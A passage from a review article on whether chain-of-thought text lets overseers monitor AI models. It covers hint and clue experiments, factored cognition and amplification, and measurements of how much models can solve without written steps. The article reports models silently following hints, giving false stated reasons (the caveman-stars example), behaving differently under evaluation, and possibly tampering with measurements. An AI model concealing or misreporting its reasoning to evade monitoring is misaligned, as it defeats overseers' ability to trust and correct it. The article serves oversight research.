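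This result has two weaknesses. The judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint had a recall of 31%, so it missed most of the real mentions. Some chains also state an answer before they end, and part of the indirect effect may come from the model repeating that answer. Still, the result shows that a chain can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. This is only moderately reassuring for an overseer, because if a hint leads the model to write a persuasive argument and then follow it, the argument is part of the computation but still conceals why the model made it.

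Zaman and Srivastava also argue that chains often omit influences because of compression, since no short text can list them all. They sampled many chains for each question and measured how often at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, the rate reached about 90% at $k = 16$. But the chance of at least one mention rises with $k$ whatever the reason for the omissions. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give 89%, and an overseer who reads one chain would still miss it 87% of the time.

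### Clues too complex to use silently

A more serious objection to the hint experiments is that copying an answer takes almost no computation. Models can follow a hint like "The professor thinks B" without writing down any intermediate results, so their failure to mention it is weak evidence about harder reasoning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It first had to fix a flaw in Anthropic's earlier tests, in which the hint pointed to the correct option and researchers took a switch to that option as proof that the model had used it. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same questions with no hint at all, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second run. Some of the supposedly concealed hints may therefore have had no effect. (Young's design is less exposed to this, because its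 hints point to a wrong option and the models ran without random sampling.)

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. A simple one stated the answer, while a harder one might hide it in a fake software update as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, they measured how often the model could work out the answer at once, without writing. The models could do this at least 99% of the time for every clue METR took from Anthropic.

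METR examined 21,272 runs on two Claude models and one Qwen model, with clues that the models could use at most 1% of the time without writing out steps. Only three runs had a chain that plausibly failed both to show the main steps of working out the clue and to mention the clue. But the models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging that they had used a clue, even when the clue was complex.

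In one of its attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, METR told a model to think like a caveman who gets answers from trees and stars. The model wrote that 56,892 leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 100, and then that it had counted 92 stars in the sky. It needed this arithmetic for the clue, but its story about where the number came from was false. An overseer could learn from this text how the model reached 92, but would be misled if they believed the model's stated reasons.

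METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains without seeing the clues and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. It caught about 99% even for clues the solver could use without writing out any steps, because models that didn't mention a clue still tended not to write a convincing solution. Detection was probably easier here than it would be in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR used an odd prompt to push the models to use them. The runs without clues also came from easier problems and used different prompts.

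More recent models show a similar split between simple and complex hints. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models on up to 60 questions each. With a simple hint towards a wrong option, every model silently chose that option more often than it did without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a hint that took some calculation, the increase was never more than about 5 points. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to work out the complex hints silently, or they may just have been less inclined to follow them.

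In a follow-up, Dhoot separately measured whether each model could decode a hint without writing, and found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. Across all combinations of model and hint, they concealed the decoding in less than 30% of the cases where they followed the hint. This suggests that much of the openness in these experiments comes from habit rather than necessity.

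METR's result therefore limits the report view without refuting it. It suggests that long calculations tend to leave true steps in the text. But many influences an overseer cares about are as simple as a professor's opinion. METR's examples include a model that considers an applicant's protected characteristics when reading a CV, and one that behaves slightly differently when being evaluated.

### Whether a chain of thought can be an explanation

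Barez and colleagues conclude more broadly from the hint experiments and the tracing that current chains of thought should not be used to interpret a model without further checks. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

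Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect the problem to persist. A transformer does many things in parallel, while text is sequential. A model asked for the square root of 144 might, in the same pass, recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a procedure for square roots, and match the question to similar ones from training. They argue that a sequential account can capture at most one of these routes, so it will typically leave out causes that mattered.

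"At most one" seems too strong, since a text can give several reasons for the same answer. The argument is also mainly about what happens inside a pass. Even if a written "95" doesn't show how the model added 36 and 59, the next pass can start from it. The model does computation for every line that it doesn't write down, but it doesn't follow that the sequence of lines is made up.

Sometimes the written steps don't follow from one another. Barez and colleagues describe cases, which Arcuschin and colleagues documented in 2025, where a model makes a mistake in its text and later proceeds as if it had not. In their illustration, a model works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. That answer doesn't follow from the text, so the 13 must have come from somewhere else. Researchers look for the same thing systematically by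 cutting or corrupting the steps.

The two sides' practical recommendations are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can be incomplete and still give enough insight for a particular purpose, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Both want researchers to test whether the steps affect the answer. They disagree about what to conclude from an omission alone. Zaman and Srivastava have the stronger argument here, because leaving out a cause makes an account incomplete, but it takes further evidence to show that the steps it does contain are false or have no effect on the answer.

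Barez and colleagues also consider the reply that a justification can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. The justification would not describe what the model did, but a doctor could still check it against the patient's symptoms. They object that such justifications invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors in the matching. If the model matched a patient to the wrong cases, the doctor would catch the mistake only if the textbook argument was also visibly wrong.

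## The view that stepwise work is a replacement, to be checked in its own right

If a model copies a diagnosis and gives a textbook justification for it, a doctor can check the justification but not the copying. One way around this is to design a procedure, such as listing the symptoms, looking up which illnesses cause each one and comparing the lists, and have a model carry out each part separately. The diagnosis is then whatever the procedure produces. If the parts are right and fit together properly, it doesn't matter whether the model would have taken the same route in one pass.

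Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought developed this view in the late 2010s. They meant the decomposed system to work differently from a single mind or a single network, and people could trust it because each part was small enough for a person to do or check. On this view, it is not a problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method and describes another, because nobody relies on the description. But the view's defenders have to show that hard tasks can be split into checkable parts, and that the resulting system is good enough for people to use it in place of the one-pass model.

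### Delegation and amplification

Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each and whose answers arrive immediately. Together they do 25 hours of work. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the next layer adds 2,500 hours, but nobody works longer than 15 minutes or needs to understand the whole problem. Ought calls the first layer a "one-step amplification" of you. It is an open question which tasks you still could not do with any number of layers.

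Such a tree soon becomes too large to run, since every layer multiplies the number of workers by 100. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model to stand in for the tree. A human expert $H$ breaks a question into several subquestions, has copies of the current model $X$ answer them, and combines the results into an answer. They call this combined system $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ and train $X$ to predict its answers.

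$X$ starts by answering at random, so at first it learns to answer only the questions that the human can answer without help. The human can then use $X$ to answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns in turn. At each stage the human with several copies of $X$ does a little better than $X$ alone, and $X$ learns from that gap. The method needs no outside measure of a good answer, because the human's way of combining the parts defines what counts as good.

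Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the human. One task concerned a shuffle of 64 items, and the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the shuffle. To find where item $x$ goes after 40 repetitions, the program asks where it goes after 20, and then where that result goes after another 20:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

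The program can look up a single shuffle directly, so $X$ learns small numbers of repetitions first and builds up to larger ones. On all five tasks, $X$ learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits up questions and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, since a few lines of code could decompose these.

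The finished $X$ answers the question about 40 repetitions in one pass, without first answering the one about 20. Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not mirror the structure used in training and may treat the problem as a whole. They consider this a strength, because working on pieces separately can be very inefficient. But amplification then uses steps to decide what the model should answer, and produces a model that reaches its answers by a method nobody has checked. The model also only approximates the tree. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* uses chess as an example: an unlimited tree of helpers could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but a model trained by amplification could not.

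A developer can use stepwise work as a replacement in two ways. One is to run the decomposed procedure for every question, which leaves its parts available to inspect. The other is to use the procedure only to produce training data, in which case the parts are evidence about that data but not about the computation behind a later answer.

### Process-based and outcome-based systems

Ought extended the contrast between process and outcome supervision to whole systems. In a process-based system, people understand what each component is for and judge it by how well it does that job, whereas they judge an outcome-based system only by its final result. Ought describes factored cognition as a prerequisite for process supervision, since nobody can supervise a model's reasoning until it has been made explicit.

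Dividing a system into separate components does not ensure that people can understand what each one does. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go and chess at expert level, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that picks moves. Ought notes that DeepMind trained the three networks together to win games, so the network that predicts changes need not describe the game in a way a person would recognise. A question-answering system could have the same problem. Developers could train one network to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarise them, each on human examples of that job. If they then adjust the first network to raise the ratings of the final answers, it may learn to write queries that lead to highly rated answers for reasons nobody understands.

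Ought prefers process partly because outcomes can be slow, and also because it avoids rewarding a system for making its results *look* good. A capable enough system trained on outcomes might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job.

They also admit that competition favours end-to-end training. Starting from any sensible decomposition, a developer can usually improve a chosen score by training the whole system end to end, but the components then gradually lose their meaning. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced earlier structured ones. Ought called this triumph of outcomes the "bitter lesson". A process that people can check is therefore of limited use if it performs much worse than the one it replaces, so the experiments on performance are central to the view.

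### Experiments with people

Ought began with human participants because language models in 2018 were too weak to do the parts. In a programming relay that autumn, each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen it. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of work, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 people took turns and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. This is weak evidence against decomposition, as Ought spread the players thinly, gave them no practice and had no proper comparison group. It does show a drawback of limited context, since people can make mistakes that they would need to see more of the work to notice.

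A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people can *check* work in pieces. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants judged the steps without reading the review. One participant might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another might see the main claim and the subclaims and have to assume the subclaims were true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

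When participants saw no argument, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than chance. Ought then compared one-step arguments, in which quotations directly support the claim, with two-level arguments of about four steps each.

| | Claims that passed | Of these, actually true | True claims that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arguments | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Two-level arguments | 11 | 10 | 14 |

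False claims rarely passed, as intended, but more than half of the true ones failed. The comparison is also too favorable, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the data, to keep false claims out. Under a more ordinary rule, where a step passes if the 25th-percentile judgment is above 50%, only 60% of the two-level claims that passed were true, compared with about half of all the claims. The advantage of the deeper arguments depends on a single claim out of 11, so there is no real evidence that splitting an argument further made it easier to check.

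The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds right until one learns from elsewhere in the review that one is a college graduate. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. Given a short quotation $q$, a false claim $S$ looks likely, and given the whole text $t$ it does not:

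$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The second expert could use only 200 characters to rebut a step, but the evidence against the claim was often scattered across a 5,000-character review. For eight of the nine false claims that passed under the more ordinary rule, judges overlooked that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. These experts were not trying to hide the gaps, as a dishonest expert might.

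Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help. They might, since many judges disagreed about the same step, which suggests that the task was confusing. But the claims were also unusually favourable, because Ought's own staff wrote them, with instructions to choose ones that a two-level argument would support well.

### Early results with language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, let researchers try decomposition on a machine. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave the model nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Some prompts contained examples with only the answers, while others contained examples worked from the innermost bracket outwards.

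| Depth of nesting | Answer at once | With steps | Steps containing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% |

Filling the space before the answer with blanks did slightly worse than answering at once, much like the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried. So the gain came from the written results rather than from the extra tokens alone.

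All these steps were in one piece of text. In a second test, on functions defined in terms of other functions, EleutherAI split the work between separate runs. It used one prompt to ask the model which values it needed first, and another to give it those values and ask for the result. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22.0% on the simplest version, but was only 0.9% on the most complex. The published example prompt contains errors (it gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38), so a corrected prompt might have done better.

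On word problems from the MathQA dataset, worked examples raised accuracy only from 20.8% to 22.5%, when guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI thinks the steps were still too large. A solution might use the rule that distance is speed times time without stating it, so the model had to infer it in a single pass.

The distinction between a step that is short to write and a step that is easy to do is still useful, although GPT-3's arithmetic is now only of historical interest. A three-line written solution to a word problem can leave out the only difficult decision.

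### Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

The most direct comparison of a chain of thought with factored cognition is by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They used an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They prompted it for an ordinary chain of thought and for two kinds of decomposition:

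- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one piece of text.
- In factored decomposition, it first writes a list of subquestions. Separate runs answer them, each with only its own subquestion (and some general examples) as input. The model fills these answers into any subquestions that depend on them, and repeats this until it has what it needs. A final run receives the original question along with all the subquestions and answers.

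One of their questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no. A model writing a chain of thought sees this remark before it recalls when The Shins formed, and could shift the date to suit the user. In factored decomposition, the run that recalls the date receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?", so the user's opinion can't influence its answer. That run answers 1996, another answers 2004 for Paramore, and the final run has to take both dates into account.

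This protection follows from how the system passes information and does not depend on the model's honesty. But it covers only the middle stage. The run that chooses the subquestions receives the user's remark, and could choose slanted ones or copy the remark into them. The final run also receives the remark, and could ignore the dates.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured in two ways how much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for an answer, to see how much of the reasoning the model needed to reach its usual answer. They also had the model insert a mistake into one step, let it write the rest, and counted how often the final answer changed. To look for unstated influences, they used two tests from Turpin and colleagues. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct option was "A" in every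 example in the prompt. The written reasoning essentially never mentioned the user's suggestion or the pattern of "A" answers.

| | One-pass answer | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
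| Change in accuracy, wrong answer suggested | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy, examples all "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The two middle rows suggest that the answer depends more on the text when the text consists of subquestions and answers. It is less clear whether this makes the reasoning more faithful, because a model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it a line later would keep its answer and score badly, even though it used the text.

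The suggested-answer results are the clearest evidence for isolation. When the model wrote its subquestions in a single text, its accuracy fell by 29.1 points, more than with an ordinary chain of thought. With separate runs, it fell by only 9.2 points, so the benefit came from the fresh contexts, not the question-and-answer format. If these drops are measured from the accuracies in the top row, factored decomposition goes from the least accurate of the three methods to the most accurate when the user suggests a wrong answer. The remaining 9.2-point drop is about what one would expect when the first and last stages can still see the suggestion, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure which stage was responsible.

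On ordinary questions, isolation lost most of the accuracy gained by reasoning. A chain of thought was 6.3 points more accurate than a one-pass answer, while factored decomposition was only 2.1 points more accurate. Factored decomposition beat the one-pass answer by 6 points on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, but was 2.3 points worse on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The OpenBookQA difference is only seven questions out of 300 and could be chance, though one would expect a loss there because many simple science questions have no natural parts.

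Radhakrishnan and colleagues found some of the causes by reading the transcripts. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and then repeated them.

This weakness can also make isolation look better than it is. In an additional test, users described their political or philosophical views and then asked a related question. An unbiased model should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed 4.7% of the time with a chain of thought and 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues warn against counting the higher rate as a success. The model was openly trying to work out what the user would want to hear, and the separate runs probably failed to pass that information along. A fresh context removes relevant information as readily as irrelevant information, so a test in which all the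 removed information is harmful will show only the benefit of isolation.

### A million steps, and a puzzle with fewer than 200

More recently, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took isolation much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier study, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks.

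Their system, MAKER, uses a separate run for every move. Each run receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several runs attempt the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of any other. It also discards any reply that is badly formatted or too long, because such replies were more often wrong. MAKER made every move correctly with $k = 3$ and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model not trained for long reasoning.

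The arithmetic explains why voting on single moves is so effective. If each run is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting through $s$ moves without a mistake is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If $p = 0.999$, a million-move solution has practically no chance of being correct without voting ($k = 1$). The chance is about 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each run had to produce a long sequence of moves, the compute needed would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, because two runs would hardly ever agree on every move.

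This is the best demonstration so far that a decomposed system can reliably do something that the same kind of model could not do in one go. It is also about as favourable a case as one could find, because people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a short program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version in which models propose the decomposition and vote on it themselves.

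The formula also holds only if the model usually gets each step right. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this with Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 168 for $n = 12$. They again supplied the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely made a mistake on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same mistake. Voting makes this worse because the wrong answer wins. Because the next run receives only the resulting position, no later run can detect the mistake.

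Pushkin and Abbé therefore restored some of the context. When the runs disagree about a move, their system has the model plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote among these plans on the disputed move. Planning ahead gives the model a chance to correct a bad move, because a bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

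| | $n = 11$ | $n = 12$ | $n = 13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per run | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per run, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Looking ahead after disagreements | 100% | 56% | 76% |

A method close to the one that completed a million moves in one puzzle therefore failed, with a different model, on a puzzle of 195 moves. The difficulty of the hardest step mattered more than the number of steps. Looking ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system still accepts a move immediately if the first votes all agree, even if they are all wrong. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better.

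The repair works by making the pieces bigger, which is a problem for an overseer. A run that plans eight moves ahead does more unexamined work than one that makes a single move, and more information could influence it. The amount of isolation that makes a system easiest to check may not make it most accurate.

### Knowledge that does not split

The most serious objection to the approach is that a decomposed system may lack some of the knowledge in the model it is built from. Much expertise is trained judgement. For example, an experienced reader can tell that a critic admired a film even when no single sentence states it. In Ought's experiment, this kind of indirect evidence contributed to half of the cases where a true claim failed. One review described scene after scene of a woman putting up with rude and hostile people. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, but the expert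 could not find a quotation that would convince someone who had read nothing else.

Stuhlmüller himself raised another case, learning, in 2018. Someone who reaches the middle of a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier problems and built up a sense of what tends to work. If each person can spend at most 15 minutes on the subject, the system has to replace this sense with explicit notes that a newcomer can use at once, and he was not sure how to do that.

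*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes a more general complaint. Christiano's plan has many adjustable parts, and the paper's author had found that his answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse, and could see no single way to set all the parts that would make the plan work.

Christiano and colleagues defend decomposition by replying that it doesn't have to be efficient and that the subanswers only have to help *at all*. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from the difference and the process can repeat. They also point out that copies can work one after another, so the tasks don't have to be parallel, and that organisations of people often outperform individuals.

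The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks, since employees stay for years and know what their colleagues are working on. The point about small improvements is stronger, but it shows only how a model could keep improving during training, not that it would catch up with one trained directly on results. It also assumes that every stage brings a gain. If a model judges a whole film review better than it can by piecing together quotations, adding more copies of the model gives it nothing to learn from.

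Another reply is that decomposition can in principle handle any task if someone finds the right way to split it up, because people following simple rules and passing notes can carry out any algorithm. This is true, but a single pass of a language model is already split into multiplications and additions, and a person could check each of them without learning anything about why the model thinks the critic liked the film. The pieces have to mean something on their own. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most tasks have a level between arithmetic and the whole problem that people can still put into words, and they leave open which tasks lack one.

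Defenders can also say that decomposition still uses trained judgement, because a model applies everything it has learned to each subquestion. Only judgements that depend on the whole problem are lost, and a designer can reduce that loss by making the pieces larger. Ought thought that systems could use some outcome-based parts and still be safe if they were mostly process-based. This seems the most practical answer, and the results on Checkers Jumping support it. But the model still solves each larger piece in one pass, so if the difficult judgement falls within a single piece, an overseer who checks how the pieces fit together doesn't check that judgement.

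Amplification offers another way to recover what is lost when a task is split into pieces, because the trained model can develop its own sense of the whole task. It could become both faster and wiser than the tree that trained it. But people trusted the tree because they could check its parts, and the trained model does not have those parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore adds a further safeguard, in which the amplified system examines the model whenever it changes during training. To do this, the amplified system needs some way to tell what the model is doing when it answers in one pass.

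## How much models can do without writing steps

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps is a simple first test of what the steps contribute. If the model solves 90% of a set of problems with steps and 20% without them, the steps are probably adding computation that it can't do otherwise, whereas if it solves 88% without them, they may be optional. This matters to an overseer because a model can leave out of its text only the work it can do without writing it down.

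A model that has spent most of its later training reasoning in text might do badly without written steps because it lacks practice rather than capacity. A model that does almost as well without the steps may still use them when it writes them. The difference in performance with and without steps is also hard to measure.

### Two baselines, two answers

Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between stepwise and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the "direct" answer. To see how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models and compared stepwise answers with two kinds of direct answer. In one, they only asked the model to answer directly. In the other, they forced it to, and cut the answer off after 16 tokens.

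On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the average model used more than 16 tokens in 43% of the answers requested from it. The rate was also 43% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Rates for individual models on GSM8K ranged from 0% to 100%. Models also exceeded 16 tokens more often on harder questions, where steps are most likely to help.

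These long answers scored closer to stepwise answers than to forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions where the requested answer came out long, it was correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with deliberate steps. Where the requested answer was short, it was correct 24.3% of the time and the forced answer 27.9%. So forcing an answer doesn't seem to lower accuracy much by itself, and most of the difference between the baselines comes from reasoning that the researchers had asked the models to leave out.

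If long requested answers score like stepwise ones and short ones like forced ones, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}$$

where $w$ is the share of requested answers that are long. Ariel and colleagues tried this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Its gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested ones. The measured gain was 2.7.

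| Gain of Qwen4-Max from written steps, in points | Over requested answers | Over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 8.0 | 16.2 |

According to the second column, steps let Qwen4-Max solve about one more competition mathematics problem in six, although the first column alone would suggest that it hardly needs them.

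The choice of baseline also affects whether stronger models seem to gain more from writing steps. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were ten points more accurate gained 10.7 points more from steps. In the same comparison with requested answers, the difference was 0.3 points. On GSM8K, stronger models gained more with one baseline and less with the other.

Forced answers are the better baseline for measuring what a model can do in one pass, although at least one model behaved oddly when the researchers began its reply. But they are often unavailable. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, and forcing an answer requires an interface that lets the researcher write the start of the reply. With such models, researchers can ask for a very short answer and check the developer's count of hidden reasoning tokens, but they have to trust that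 the count is accurate.

### Which tasks need steps

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 survey by Sprague and colleagues, found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The newer results broadly agree. The one-third of open-weight models that benefited most gained 69 points over requested answers on GSM8K, 56 on MATH-500 and 26 on BIG-Bench Hard. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from passages in the prompt, the median gain was only 0.7 points. This makes sense if attention can pick out the relevant sentences directly, leaving the model little to work out in sequence.

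The benefit of written steps also varies between models on the same type of task. On grade-school mathematics, some small models gain dozens of points from writing steps, while Qwen4-Max gains 6.1 points even compared with forced answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gets 97% on a similar set of problems without writing any steps. Whether mathematics needs written steps therefore depends on how hard the problems are and how strong the model is, and models have been getting stronger.

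### How long a problem fits into one pass

The UK government's AI Security Institute summarises its tests of frontier models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that the institute tested got beyond problems of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

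*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, covers more kinds of task but gives a much less certain number. A no-CoT time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model solves half the time without written reasoning. The researchers took 37 sets of problems from an earlier paper called *Think Fast*, 31 of which need only a single token as the answer. They then fitted a curve to the results on those 31, which amounts to

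$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's success rate, corrected for guessing, on tasks that take a person time $t$. The horizon is $h$, and $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For Astra, the best fit was $h$ = 150 minutes and $b$ = 0.276. With $b$ this small, the curve is almost flat. It predicts 80% success on tasks that would take a person one minute and 27% on tasks that would take 96 hours, which is hard to believe. The collection has few long tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the data provide little evidence of where its ability ends.

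The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The upper end of that range comes mostly from the assumption. The median estimate is 1.6 hours if the researchers add only one imaginary set, of 32-hour problems, and 13 minutes if they add twenty, starting at 1 hour. Some readers objected that Astra might well solve a fair share of real two-hour tasks, and the data don't rule this out. The lower end is more stable. With no imaginary tasks, the range starts at 13 minutes. If the researchers instead drop every set that Astra has nearly mastered, they get 9 minutes, though this probably makes the estimate too low.

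By the same method, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The two models' ranges overlap, so the horizons alone don't prove a jump. Comparing the models on the same 37 sets of problems is more convincing. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and it scored 19.5 points higher on average across all 37.

| Correct without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
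|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

*Think Fast* gave a median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the guess of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra is right, it passed 7 minutes well before 2028 and may already have reached 30.

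The horizon also varies a lot between sets of problems. Sixteen sets gave a usable horizon of their own, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for checking an AI agent's actions for sabotage, and half were under 3 minutes. The sabotage figure is probably so high because a person has to read a long record line by line, while a transformer processes the whole record at once. Human time measures how much work a task is for a person, which can be very different from the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

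The result also depends on the 50% threshold. Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks up to about a minute and a half long, or one minute without the imaginary tasks. So Astra can do some long problems in one pass, but not reliably.

Sudoku and KenKen are probably hard for Astra because a solver usually has to try something, find a contradiction and go back. This is mildly reassuring for the argument that dangerous plans would show up in the text, which depends on such plans needing repeated revision. But solving puzzles with strict rules is very different from planning a theft of model weights, and the two may well need different amounts of writing.

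### Chains of linked facts

Questions that link several facts test sequential work more directly, since the model can't look up the second fact until it has the first. In September 2026, one researcher wrote 24 prompts, mostly questions of this kind, and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher instructed the models to "emit the final answer on your very first token". OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer.

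In one set of questions, the model has to identify the person a city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. Longer versions describe the city indirectly.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| By its position on a river | 70% | 0% |
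| As above, with the river identified by a town on it | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with the town identified as a scientist's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

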